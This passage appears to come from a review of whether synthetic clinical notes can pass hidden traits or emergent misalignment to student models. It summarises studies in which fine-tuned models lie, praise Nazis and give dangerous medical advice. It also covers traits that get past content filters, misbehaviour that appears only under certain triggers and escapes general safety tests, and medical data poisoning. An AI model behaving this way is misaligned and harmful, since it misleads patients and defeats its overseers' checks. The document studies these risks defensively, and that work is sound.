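The third explanation stays closest to the theorem. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, use a kernel, a measure of how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. They ask how copying the generator on unrelated inputs changes the student's answers to the questions that reveal the trait. In the simplest case, with one step each, the change is

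$$\Delta z \approx -\eta\,\eta_T\, M M^{\top} \nabla L_T$$

Here $z$ is the student's scores for the possible answers, $\eta$ and $\eta_T$ are the step sizes of the student and the generator, and $\nabla L_T$ is the gradient of the generator's loss with respect to its answer scores. The matrix $M$ describes how strongly training on the unrelated input affects the answers. Multiplying $M$ by its transpose $M^{\top}$ is like squaring a number, which never gives a negative result, so the student's answers cannot move against the direction in which the generator learned. In the two-weight model, $M$ is $-1$ and its square is 1, so the formula gives the same 0.01 increase in reassurance.

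If the generator and student start from different weights, the two halves of the product no longer match and the guarantee no longer holds. In Li and colleagues' digit test, the student recognised 75% of digits when it shared the generator's starting weights and 10% when it did not. Training only the layers used by both kinds of output gave 73% accuracy, while freezing those layers gave 8%. The trait therefore passes through the layers that both tasks use.

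The kernel account also explains why the number of training outputs affects the size of the transfer. A student that copies a single output learns very little about the generator's weights, as in the two-weight example. Accuracy in the digit test rose steeply as the number of extra outputs grew from one to about five or ten. A language model provides many outputs because it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

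For training over many steps, the researchers split each change in the student's answers into one part that always favours the trait and two that may point in any direction. They treat the other two as noise that averages out, but do not prove that it does. Kitkana and Arora found a weak but lasting agreement, which is consistent with this account.

The team then repeated the animal experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. The student chose cats 91.1% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the base model and 2.9% for the control student. This result supports the kernel explanation only indirectly, and the researchers extend that explanation to language models mainly by analogy. Transfer was weaker with medical questions than with numbers.

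### Where the explanations agree and differ

In all three explanations, the signal consists of small regularities that add up during training, and the text doesn't need to contain a coded message. The explanations are also largely compatible. The positions where an owl-loving generator would choose a different token are probably those where the owl prompt changes the probabilities most, so they should contribute heavily to the log-linear score.

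Schrodi's team finds the signal concentrated in a small share of tokens, while Aden-Ali's team finds it spread thinly over the texts in the whole dataset. Both findings can be true because a sequence of 30 tokens would contain about two to five divergence tokens, so most sequences could still contribute a little.

Researchers disagree more about what the student learns. Blank and colleagues argue that it mostly learns a steering vector. They measured how the system prompt shifted the generator's internal activations and removed that shift while the generator wrote its numbers, which almost eliminated the transfer. Across 16 animals, the preference also failed to transfer when the animal's vector could not change the base model's preference. Hadley and Gultepe found such a vector in students whose generator had been controlled by one, but not in students whose generator had a system prompt.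 The two teams used different models and calculated their vectors differently, which may explain the conflict. The trait can also be more complex than a preference. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students became better at counting letters after training on a generator's answers to unrelated requests, an ability that no system prompt the researchers tried could match.

For a hospital, the most important difference between the two accounts is what they predict when the student and the generator have different base models. The kernel account does not guarantee that a trait will transfer to such a student, while the log-linear account predicts that some effects will. Experiments support each account in its own setting. Number sequences written by a generator seldom influenced unrelated models, but preference data selected with the log-linear score did influence them. *Verbalizing Subliminal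 Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also draws this contrast.

Researchers who generate synthetic notes often select which ones to use. He et al., for example, used a language model to help choose which generated X-ray reports to keep. If the log-linear account is right, a model that selects notes could influence the student even if it wrote none of them and had a different base model from the student. The effect would probably be much weaker than in Aden-Ali's experiments, where the researchers deliberately picked the examples that best matched one trait.

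## Whether hidden transfer would occur with clinical notes

No published experiment appears to have used clinical notes to carry a hidden trait from one model to another. Searches of PubMed and the largest preprint server for AI research late in 2026 found none. The most similar experiments used answers to medical questions, summaries of news stories and paraphrased sentences. Their results make it plausible that notes could carry a trait from a generator to a student with the same base model. The effect is probably much weaker between models with different bases, unless the notes contain faint traces of the trait's meaning.

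### Generator and student from the same base model

Cloud and colleagues tested whether animal preferences pass through number sequences between GPT-4o and the three sizes of GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano), using every combination of generator and student. Students reliably picked up the preference from a generator of their own type. Mismatched pairs did not, except that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed preferences to each other. According to an OpenAI developer, those two models started from the same weights, while mini and nano did not. In a second set of tests, GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B also passed preferences mainly to copies of themselves. The researchers used only animals that both models in a test could pass on to their own copies, so the choice of animal does not explain the failures.

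Product names are a poor guide to whether two models share starting weights. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 do, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini do not. A hospital that used two models from one company would have to ask the company.

A different base model weakens the effect but may not remove it. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen model that favoured cats. The Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57 to 80% of answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. This small shift took a hundred times as many sequences as the owl experiment used.

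Hidden transfer may also not require identical starting weights. In tests with small digit classifiers, Cloud and colleagues found transfer when the student had different starting weights but behaved like the generator's starting model. They suggest that the same could happen with larger models, since developers often train one model to imitate another. MedGemma 1.5, for example, learned to match the probabilities of larger teacher models. If a hospital trained MedGemma on notes from one of those teachers, the two models might be similar enough for a hidden trait to pass between them. This is an inference from tests on image classifiers with a few layers.

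### Phantom transfer

The best-known evidence for transfer across model families comes from *Phantom Transfer* by Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026). They instructed a generator model to favour a particular country, religion or politician and had it give short answers to everyday requests. They then deleted every answer in which a word filter or a language model detected the preference. The remaining answers looked like ordinary training data for a concise assistant.

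Student models from several companies still acquired the preference. After training on answers from Google's Gemma 3, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan 96% of the time when asked for its favourite in the relevant category. Llama 3.1 8B did so 74% of the time, and Google's newer Gemma 4 only 6%. With Catholicism as the target, the figures were 12%, 40% and 38% respectively. Control students named neither. Transfer was not strongest between closely related models, as it should have been if shared weights had carried the preference.

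Faint traces of meaning are a more likely explanation. Draganov's team trained a classifier to sort single answers into five groups, one clean and one for each of four targets. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the answers still contained some recognisable sign of their origin. In the Catholicism data, Feng and colleagues found that about one answer in 200 contained a word that hints at the religion without naming it, such as "grace" or "reverence". When they gave the original filter's instructions to a different model, Google's Gemini, it rejected about half of a sample of these answers, compared with 2% of the others. They then generated new data and filtered it with Gemini. Students trained on the result named Catholicism about half as often, though this comparison used a single training run.

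Phantom transfer is therefore weak evidence that meaningless statistical signals can pass between model families. But it shows that traces too faint for a careful filter to catch can pass between them, and clinical notes leave plenty of room for such traces. For example, a generator might use "worsen" more often than "persist" when advising patients on when to return. That difference has a medical meaning, and any student model could learn it. The invented hospital uses a commercial generator unrelated to its student, which would mainly protect it against signals that have no meaning.

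Draganov and colleagues also found that the share of affected text mattered more than the amount. A set with 2,000 affected answers out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. The effect should therefore be much smaller in a real record where a model drafted 5% of the progress notes than in the hospital's set of synthetic summaries, where every text comes from the same generator.

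The openness of the request also mattered. The student named the target more than half the time when all 5,000 training answers responded to very open requests, such as a request for a story, but less than a fifth of the time when they responded to moderately open ones. A generator has almost no choice of words when listing laboratory values, but it has a good deal when describing a hospital stay or writing follow-up advice.

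### Clinical generators and their students

Most published clinical students have a different base model from their generator, because developers usually have a large model write for a smaller one.

| Project | Generator | Student | Same starting weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asclepius | ChatGPT | Publicly released clinical model | No |
| Eryılmaz and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | MedGemma 27B | No, different families |
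| Woo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama models with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters | No, same family but different sizes |
| Peng and colleagues | GatorTronGPT | GatorTronS | No, different designs |
| MedGemma 1.5 | Larger teacher models | MedGemma with 4 billion parameters | No, different sizes |
| Apartsin and Aperstein's case studies | Mostly OpenAI models | Mostly small classifiers | Not for the classifiers |
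| He and colleagues | GPT-2 | GPT-2, next generation | Yes |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, next generation | Yes |

Only the model-collapse experiments by He and colleagues clearly meet the condition. But the team did not give the first model a trait and then check later models for it, so the results neither show nor rule out hidden transfer. For the other projects, the main concern remains content that someone could find by reading or counting.

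Commercial practice may differ from the published projects. Suppose a company's AI scribe drafts notes, clinicians sign them, and the company trains the next version of the scribe on the signed notes. If both versions come from the same base model, generator and student share their starting weights. If the company discarded a scribe that reassured patients too readily and restarted from the base model, but trained it on the old scribe's notes, the tendency could return even though the notes looked harmless. This is an inference from the conditions for transfer, and no published study has tested it. Clinicians' edits and notes written by people would dilute the signal.

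### Medical answers and news summaries

The experiment closest to medicine is a small part of the study by Li and colleagues. They told a Qwen2.5-7B model to love cats and had it write three kinds of text. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 examples of each kind and asked it for its favourite animal.

| Training text | Student names the cat |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.2% |
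| Answers to medical questions | 34.3% |
| Short responses to random words | 63.1% |
| Number sequences | 90.8% |

Medical text carried the preference, though less well than the others. The figure needs some caution. The 10,000 answers covered only 30 factual questions, such as a request to explain the symptoms of pneumonia in one sentence, with an average of more than 300 answers each. The generator was told to fill its answers with love for the animal, and the filter removed only answers containing "cat" or "cats", so a mention of kittens would have passed. Li and colleagues also compared the medical student with the untrained base model, not with a control student trained on ordinary medical answers. Some of the 34.3% could therefore come from visible hints or from the training itself.

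Under their kernel account, the figure is lower because medical questions have little in common with questions about favourite animals, so training on the first has less effect on answers to the second. If this is right, the result may underestimate the risk from a medical trait, such as a tendency to reassure patients. That tendency would appear in medical advice, which has far more in common with discharge summaries than answers about favourite animals do, though nobody has measured the overlap.

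Other experiments also suggest that transfer is stronger when a model's use resembles its training. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) trained students on a generator's step-by-step reasoning about mathematics and everyday questions. The students seldom named the generator's favourite animal when asked in the usual way, but did so more often when the question also asked for step-by-step reasoning. A hospital that trains a model on discharge summaries will normally use it to write something similar, and that similarity favours transfer.

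Egan and colleagues also tested summaries, which are closer to clinical writing than answers to isolated questions are. A Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for a particular animal summarised newspaper stories. The team removed references to the animal with word rules and GPT-4.1, then trained another copy of Qwen on 10,000 summaries. A preference for whales passed to the second model almost completely, but a preference for giraffes did not pass at all. The researchers did not explain the difference.

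News summaries, like discharge summaries, have to condense given facts, and this evidently does not stop a trait from passing. But the whale and giraffe traits are very similar, and the models, method and type of text were the same for both. A hospital could therefore learn little from a test with one harmless trait about whether another trait had passed.

### Rewritten notes

Many developers make synthetic notes by rewording real ones, which gives the generator fewer choices than writing a summary. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether wording alone can pass on a trait. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals, several times each. A second model scored how faithfully each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and they kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1.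 They also removed words related to the animal. They then trained a copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a model trained on paraphrases from a generator with no such instruction.

The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points and for eagles by 11.1. The preferences for elephants and wolves rose by between 2 and 3 points, and the 3.6-point increase for owls was not statistically significant.

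The team then had the generators paraphrase criticisms of their preferred animal. For example, a generator that preferred dolphins reworded statements that dolphins are vicious bullies. Students trained on these paraphrases still came to prefer dolphins, by 18.1 points more than the control student, and the difference for eagles was 12.8 points. The team used a second model to check the paraphrases, and it flagged very few as softening the criticism. Control students trained on the same criticisms showed no significant change from the base model.

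If hidden transfer also occurred with medical traits, training on notes full of correct warnings could make a student model more reassuring, because the tendency would lie in how the model that wrote the notes worded the warnings. Medical traits are very different from a preference for dolphins, though, and Gisler and colleagues note that they tested neither safety-related traits nor different base models. People checked the paraphrases for faithfulness only in samples that the second model had flagged.

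Clinical rewriting is usually much looser than the rewriting Gisler and colleagues tested. In a study by Liu and colleagues, Llama's versions of long hospital notes kept only about a third of the original facts. A model that changes which facts are included can leave a trace in more ways than one that changes only the wording. Clinical datasets also tend to contain many different notes, whereas Gisler's student models were trained on about ten versions of each sentence. Gisler and colleagues suspect that this repetition weakened the effect.

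The main condition for hidden transfer is still that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Liu and colleagues used small Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to rewrite notes, and a hospital could easily choose one of these as its student. If Qwen rewrote the notes and the hospital then fine-tuned the same version of Qwen on them, the setup would be the same as in Gisler's experiment.

### Social bias in stories and code

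Animal preferences are easy to measure but harmless. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, a team led from KAIST, a South Korean university, tested social stereotypes instead. They instructed a model with weakened safety training to accept a stereotype about a group, and had it write stories and computer code. They then removed every text that mentioned the group or seemed to refer to it, and trained ordinary models on the rest.

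They measured bias with questions that do not contain enough information for an answer, such as who is more likely to have committed a crime. The correct answer is always "unknown". The score is

$$\text{Bias score} = \beta \times (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times 100$$

where $\beta$ is the model's tendency to choose the stereotyped answer and accuracy is the share of questions that it answers correctly. A model with a $\beta$ of 0.5 that gets 60% of the questions right scores 20.

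Training on the stories raised the average score across four stereotypes by 25.2 points in Llama, 19.5 in Mistral and 16.4 in OLMo, an open American model. Training on code raised it by 7.9 points on average. These figures use the stage of training with the largest increase for each stereotype, so they overstate the increase a developer would get by stopping at a fixed point. After three passes through the stories, the average increase for Llama was 21.6 points.

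The increase depended on both the weakened safety training and the biased instruction. Without the instruction, the same generator's stories raised Llama's score by only 4.7 points. When a model with its safety training intact wrote the text instead, the score fell by 3 to 8 points, depending on the type of text and the length of training. Stories from an ordinary model with no biased instruction changed the score by less than 1 point.

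A hospital that uses a reputable commercial model with a neutral prompt is like this last group. For that hospital, the visible skews described earlier, such as colon cancer records with hardly any women, are a better-established danger than hidden bias. The experiment is more relevant to a hospital that downloads notes or a note generator of unknown origin.

Model family made a large difference again. Stories from a related generator raised Mistral's average score by 19.3 points, while stories from a Llama generator raised it by 6.6. OLMo's score rose by 13.5 points with its own family's stories and fell by 2.7 with Llama's. The researchers report one large increase from another family's stories, 23.17 points for prejudice against Muslims in Mistral, but they give the same figure for a larger Qwen model elsewhere, so one of the two may be a copying error. Stories can also carry faint traces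 of meaning, as in phantom transfer, so it is hard to know what was transferred between families.

Mathematics problems did not pass on the stereotypes, and the largest increase was 2.5 points. The researchers suggest that a solution with one right answer leaves too little freedom in how it is written. This cannot be a general rule, because mathematical reasoning passed on misaligned behaviour in work by Cloud and colleagues and animal preferences in work by Egan and colleagues. It would therefore be unsafe to assume that a rigid note template blocks every trait.

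The team also tried to pass on reversed stereotypes, such as that poor people are diligent. In free-form answers, the ordinary stereotypes raised the share of biased responses by 26 to 62 percentage points, and the reversed ones by only 2 to 5. The researchers suggest that this training strengthens associations the student already learned in its original training. Medical stereotypes would probably behave like the ordinary ones. GPT-4 already ranked panic disorder higher for women than for men with a blood clot in the lung, so a weak signal in the training text might be enough to bias a student with similar associations.

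### Traits and prompts

Several studies have had trouble reproducing subliminal learning. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) tested nine animal preferences in four small models from different families. When a prompt gave the generator its preference, the preference passed clearly in Qwen2.5-7B but not in the DeepSeek, Llama or Phi models. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports the weakest transfer in a Llama model. Among the Qwen models in that study, transfer through numbers increased with model size. Much of the evidence for subliminal learning, including the experiments with medical answers and news summaries, comes from Qwen2.5-7B, so those results may not apply to a hospital that uses another model.

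Transfer became much more reliable when Morgulis and Hewitt used a steering vector to change the generator's internal activations directly, and preferences then transferred in all four models. A failure to transfer from a prompted generator therefore doesn't show that a model is immune. In a clinical generator, an unwanted tendency would more often come from the model's training than from an instruction to adopt it. Cloud and colleagues found that preferences acquired through fine-tuning also transfer, but nobody has compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning as sources of a trait in medical text.

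Morgulis and Hewitt also tried eight more complicated traits, each a false or harmful statement, such as that Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple. Prompted generators failed to pass these on. Steered generators raised the probability that students assigned to the statements, though it remained low. A clinical trait such as recommending fewer heart tests for women is closer to these statements than to a favourite animal, since it links a group, a condition and a decision. Complexity does not rule out transfer, because students have acquired some complex behaviour, including misalignment and the ability to count letters. But the high percentages in the animal experiments are a poor guide to how strongly a clinical trait would transfer.

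The effect also depends on the training prompts. Schrodi and colleagues call it fragile because rewording the prompts, or mixing text from several generators, mostly suppressed it. In the experiments with numbers, the student usually trains on the same requests that the generator answered, but clinical developers often use different ones. For example, the NHS pipeline's prompts for GPT-4o are long, and a developer would probably train a student on much shorter requests. This mismatch might weaken a hidden trait considerably, but a developer who reused the generator's prompts would lose that protection.

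### How the hospital trains its model

Hospitals with limited computing power often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix of weights $W_0$, the new matrix is

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has only $r$ rows. The number $r$ is called the rank. For a matrix with 3,584 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training about 57,000 numbers instead of 12.8 million.

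Feng and colleagues found that such a small change was more likely to bring in an unwanted trait than training all the weights. They trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a generator with a preference for cats. A student with a rank of 1 named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. They suggest that a preference is a simple change to the model, and that a student with little freedom to memorise individual examples fits the data through that change instead.

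The number of different examples also mattered. With 10,000 sequences, the size of the hospital's dataset, only students with low ranks acquired the preference. With 500,000, students of every rank acquired it strongly, as did students with all their weights trained. Repeating a small set many times did not have the same effect. With enough different examples, even plain gradient descent passed on the preference, which Blank and colleagues had not achieved. Some earlier failures may therefore reflect the training settings rather than a real limit on transfer.

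These figures are close to a worst case, because Feng's team reported results for the learning rate (the size of each training step) that produced the most transfer. A hospital would more likely choose the rate at which its model best predicts notes kept out of training. When the researchers chose the rate this way, preferences for cats and dolphins still passed to low-rank students, but preferences for owls and dogs hardly did.

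The same set of notes could therefore pass on a trait in one hospital and not in another. If a supplier trained its own student model on the notes and found no inherited trait, that result would not rule out transfer at a hospital that used a different base model, rank or learning rate.

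## How small amounts of harmful medical content change a model

A clinician who sees harmful advice in a training set can recognise it, unlike the hidden traits described so far. But training on such advice can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

### From insecure code to bad medical advice

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, using data unrelated to medicine. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing an unmentioned security flaw. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Betley's team also tested the two controls described earlier, secure code and flawed code requested for a legitimate purpose, and neither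 caused broad misalignment. The team's explanation was that a legitimate request gave the model an innocent reason for writing flawed code.

The measured rate of harmful answers depends heavily on the questions. The misaligned GPT-4o gave harmful answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the team had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point this out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, where they repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. Only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became consistently misaligned after training on insecure code, but all 12 did after training on reckless medical advice.

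That contrast arose partly because the test asked about harm and safety, which overlapped with the medical training. On a separate test of truthfulness, seven of the 12 medical models got worse. Larger models also changed more. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another team's finding that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on medical data. The rate was 0 to 9% for a model with 8 billion parameters, the size of the invented hospital's model.

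Small models can be affected too. Turner and colleagues (2025) created datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the medical set also contained correct answers for comparison. Turner's team tested models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. With 14 billion parameters, they reached a rate of 40% misaligned answers, while 99% of answers remained coherent.

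In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared good and bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong answers contained more technical detail and were harder to spot.

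The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested it on 44 questions. Wrong advice caused misalignment to a similar degree in every field, while correct advice did not cause it. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. Ten of the 44 questions were about health, so a model trained on bad health advice would do badly on some of them anyway. But that cannot explain why a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly.

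Other teams have since found many more datasets that cause the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 41 datasets reported to do so, in fields that include clinical advice.

### Why the damage spreads

Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of the misalignment, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. They compared the features before and after training on bad advice. One feature that became more active after this training normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad advice.

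The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during its original training. Fine-tuning on bad advice can then reduce the loss by strengthening the model's tendency to imitate a character who would give such advice, and that character also behaves badly on other subjects.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports similar changes in four other models, which gave misaligned answers 17 to 35% of the time. Features for manipulation and sarcasm became stronger, while those for refusing requests, responding to a crisis and expressing empathy became weaker. In the OpenAI experiments, subtly wrong advice also tended to activate a feature for understatement, which responds to text that plays down events. In clinical software, understatement could lead to false reassurance, though the team did not test for that.

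Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice tends to change a model more broadly, but a model can learn to give bad advice without the broader change. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that Soligo and colleagues (2026) prevented the broader change by adding a training penalty based on the divergence between two sets of probabilities.

### How much harmful text is enough

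Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of wrong answers to find out how much bad data it takes to change a model. Dubiński and colleagues ran similar tests, but also asked questions that resembled the harmful training examples. All the results below are for GPT-4o.

| Harmful examples | Share of the set | Misalignment on standard questions | On questions resembling the harmful examples |
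|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly wrong health advice | 25% | Mild | Not tested separately |
| Insecure code, mixed with secure code | 75% | Mild | Not tested separately |
| Insecure code, mixed with general conversations | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient | 20% | 0% | 1.4 to 8.7% on three questions |

When 5% of the training data was wrong health advice, the OpenAI models gave no misaligned answers, but the "toxic persona" feature was already more active. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on data with 5% insecure code still misbehaved when a prompt asked for answers formatted as code. They call this conditional misalignment. In the recipe experiment, the model answered normally when someone was bored on a road trip but sometimes gave harmful answers when the person was on a fishing trip instead.

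In a clinical version, the summaries might contain dangerous advice only for patients on anti-clotting drugs. A student model trained on them could pass a general safety test and still give dangerous advice whenever a patient took warfarin. This example is an inference from results on recipes and code.

Good examples seem to counteract bad ones, so the effect does not depend only on the number of bad examples. Paulo and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and it gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Training on a random 5% of them, about 300 examples, had roughly the same effect, while 1% was too few. The OpenAI mixture with 5% wrong health advice also contained 300 bad examples, but it included 5,700 good ones, and the model trained on it gave no misaligned answers. The comparison is imperfect because the models and subjects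 differed.

Small amounts of harmful medical content do not always change a model. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of bad examples that share an identifying feature.

Individual examples also differ in their influence. When Paulo and colleagues removed the 20% of bad examples they estimated to be most influential, the misalignment rate fell from 45% to about 40%. Removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The most influential examples varied between models, so a hospital could not rely on a list made for a different model.

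### Whether good data reverse the effect

Later training on good data quickly removes most of the visible misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model misaligned by insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully disappeared even after longer training.

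Rao and colleagues, using Turner's financial dataset, saw a sharp improvement after only 40 good examples. Their model then seemed to resist further training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the team matched their lengths, the model became misaligned again and much of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared. They take this as a sign that emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work suggested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) disputes this, arguing that the difference in length affected only the good answers written for Rao's experiment, and that matching the lengths removed the apparent immunity but not the misalignment.

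Dubiński and colleagues also found that a model can look repaired when it is not. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to about zero on standard questions, but was still 0.41% when prompts resembled the code tasks. That rate is low, but a hospital that sends out thousands of pieces of advice might still notice the effect.

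Good data can also help during the original training. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that adding as little as 5% carefully selected safe examples reduced broad misalignment on four datasets, one of them medical. But the paper measured this reduction on general questions, on which Dubiński's models also looked safe.

### Medical misinformation in pretraining data

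Harmful text can also enter a model earlier, through the collections of web text used for pretraining. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) assessed this threat using The Pile, a popular public collection. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, give the increase in harmful completions as 4.8%.

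The corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers routinely use to test medical models. A hospital that chose a base model or a generator by these scores would not have detected the corruption. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* also concludes that benchmark scores cannot be the main evidence of safety.

Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one in five warnings was a false alarm. The method is suited to catching false relationships, such as a claim that a drug treats a disease when it does not. It would probably miss an omitted warning or an overly reassuring tone, because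 neither states a false relationship.

The 0.001% figure does not translate directly to a small set of notes. In a collection of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens of misinformation. In the hospital's 10,000 summaries, it is only 50 tokens, or a sentence or two, if each summary contains 500 tokens. Alber's team measured the spread of medical errors, not misbehaviour on unrelated subjects, so their result is not evidence of emergent misalignment.

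### What mixture of notes would be worrying

The errors that generators ordinarily make are very different from those in the experimental datasets. The mistakes in the rewritten notes described earlier, such as a blood pressure recorded as a breathing rate or an appointment with the wrong doctor, were scattered and had little in common that a student model could learn. In the bad-advice datasets, every answer was wrong in a way that could harm the person asking.

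There is some indirect evidence that this consistency matters. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tried to predict which bad behaviours would emerge. They had a language model rate how coherently each dataset pushed towards a behaviour, as opposed to containing scattered noise. A dataset's highest coherence rating correlated at 0.79 with the number of bad behaviours that emerged. But none of the datasets was designed to isolate the effect of scattered errors, so this doesn't prove that such errors are harmless.

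A generator can also make the same kind of error repeatedly. If it reassures patients too readily, it may do so in all 10,000 summaries. The fault in each summary would be much milder than those in the experimental examples, and these studies don't show whether mild faults repeated throughout a dataset have the same effect. The medical experiments also used answers to people's questions, not clinical notes. The follow-up advice at the end of a discharge summary is the part most like those answers.

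With those reservations, three kinds of mixture would be worrying for the hospital:

- About 2,500 summaries, or 25%, that give harmful advice in the same direction, such as telling patients to wait when they should return. This is the share at which wrong health advice had a visible effect on GPT-4o.
- About 500 summaries, or 5%, that give harmful advice and share a recognisable feature, such as one drug or one template. The student might then misbehave only in similar cases.
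- A few hundred harmful summaries that the hospital uses alone, for example in a final round of training for one specialty, with no good examples to counteract them.

The 50 dangerous summaries in the earlier example make up 0.5% of the set, a smaller share of harmful content than in any of these fine-tuning mixtures. There is no good evidence that so few would cause broad misalignment, but the student could still repeat the dangerous advice.

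If 500 of the 10,000 summaries were harmful, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one, but recognising it would be harder. If clinicians noticed only one in ten of the subtly wrong summaries they read, they would have about a 60% chance of finding none in the sample.

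## What fidelity, utility and privacy checks measure and what they miss

Developers usually judge synthetic health data by fidelity, utility and privacy. Each check compares two things and can detect only problems that make them differ.

| Check | Compares | With |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Words, medical concepts and patients in the synthetic notes | Those in real notes |
| Train on synthetic, test on real | Scores of a model trained on synthetic notes | Scores of a model trained on real notes |
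| Distance to the closest record | Each synthetic note | The most similar real note |
| Membership inference | An attacker's scores for records in the source data | The attacker's scores for records outside it |
| Attribute inference | Guesses about a patient made with the synthetic data | Guesses made without it |
| Planted phrases | Generated text | Made-up phrases hidden in the source data |
| Differential privacy | Possible outputs when the source data include a certain record | Possible outputs when they do not |

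Most studies run only some of these checks. Of the 59 studies that Rao and colleagues reviewed, 27.1% measured properties of the synthetic data itself, such as its likeness to real data, 44.1% involved people in the assessment, 13.6% used a language model as a judge, and only 20.3% assessed privacy. Most relied mainly on scores for a task, such as classifying notes. The field has no standard set of metrics, and papers define the categories differently. The review *Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data* counts fidelity as part of utility, while *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care* defines them separately.

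### Fidelity

For words, developers can use the Jensen–Shannon divergence described earlier. For medical concepts, a program finds the diseases and drugs in both sets of notes and compares how often each one occurs. For a number such as age, a common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{real}}(x) - F_{\text{syn}}(x) \right|$$

Here $F_{\text{real}}(x)$ is the share of real patients with a value of $x$ or less, and $F_{\text{syn}}(x)$ is the same share for synthetic patients. If 40% of real patients are 60 or younger but 55% of synthetic patients are, $D$ is at least 0.15.

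Koul and colleagues suggest, as an example, that the real and synthetic distributions should diverge by no more than 10%. *Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling* sets a target of at least 0.90 for how well synthetic data preserve the correlations between variables. Both figures come from work on tabular health data, not notes.

*Instruction-Tuning LLaMA for Synthetic Medical Note Generation in Swedish and English* (Kiefer, Alabi and colleagues, 2025) reports fidelity, utility and privacy checks on the same synthetic notes. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 89,098 real discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, each paired with descriptions of its diagnosis codes. For the fidelity check, they had the model write a summary for each of 13,378 other lists of codes and compared the results with the real summaries for those lists.

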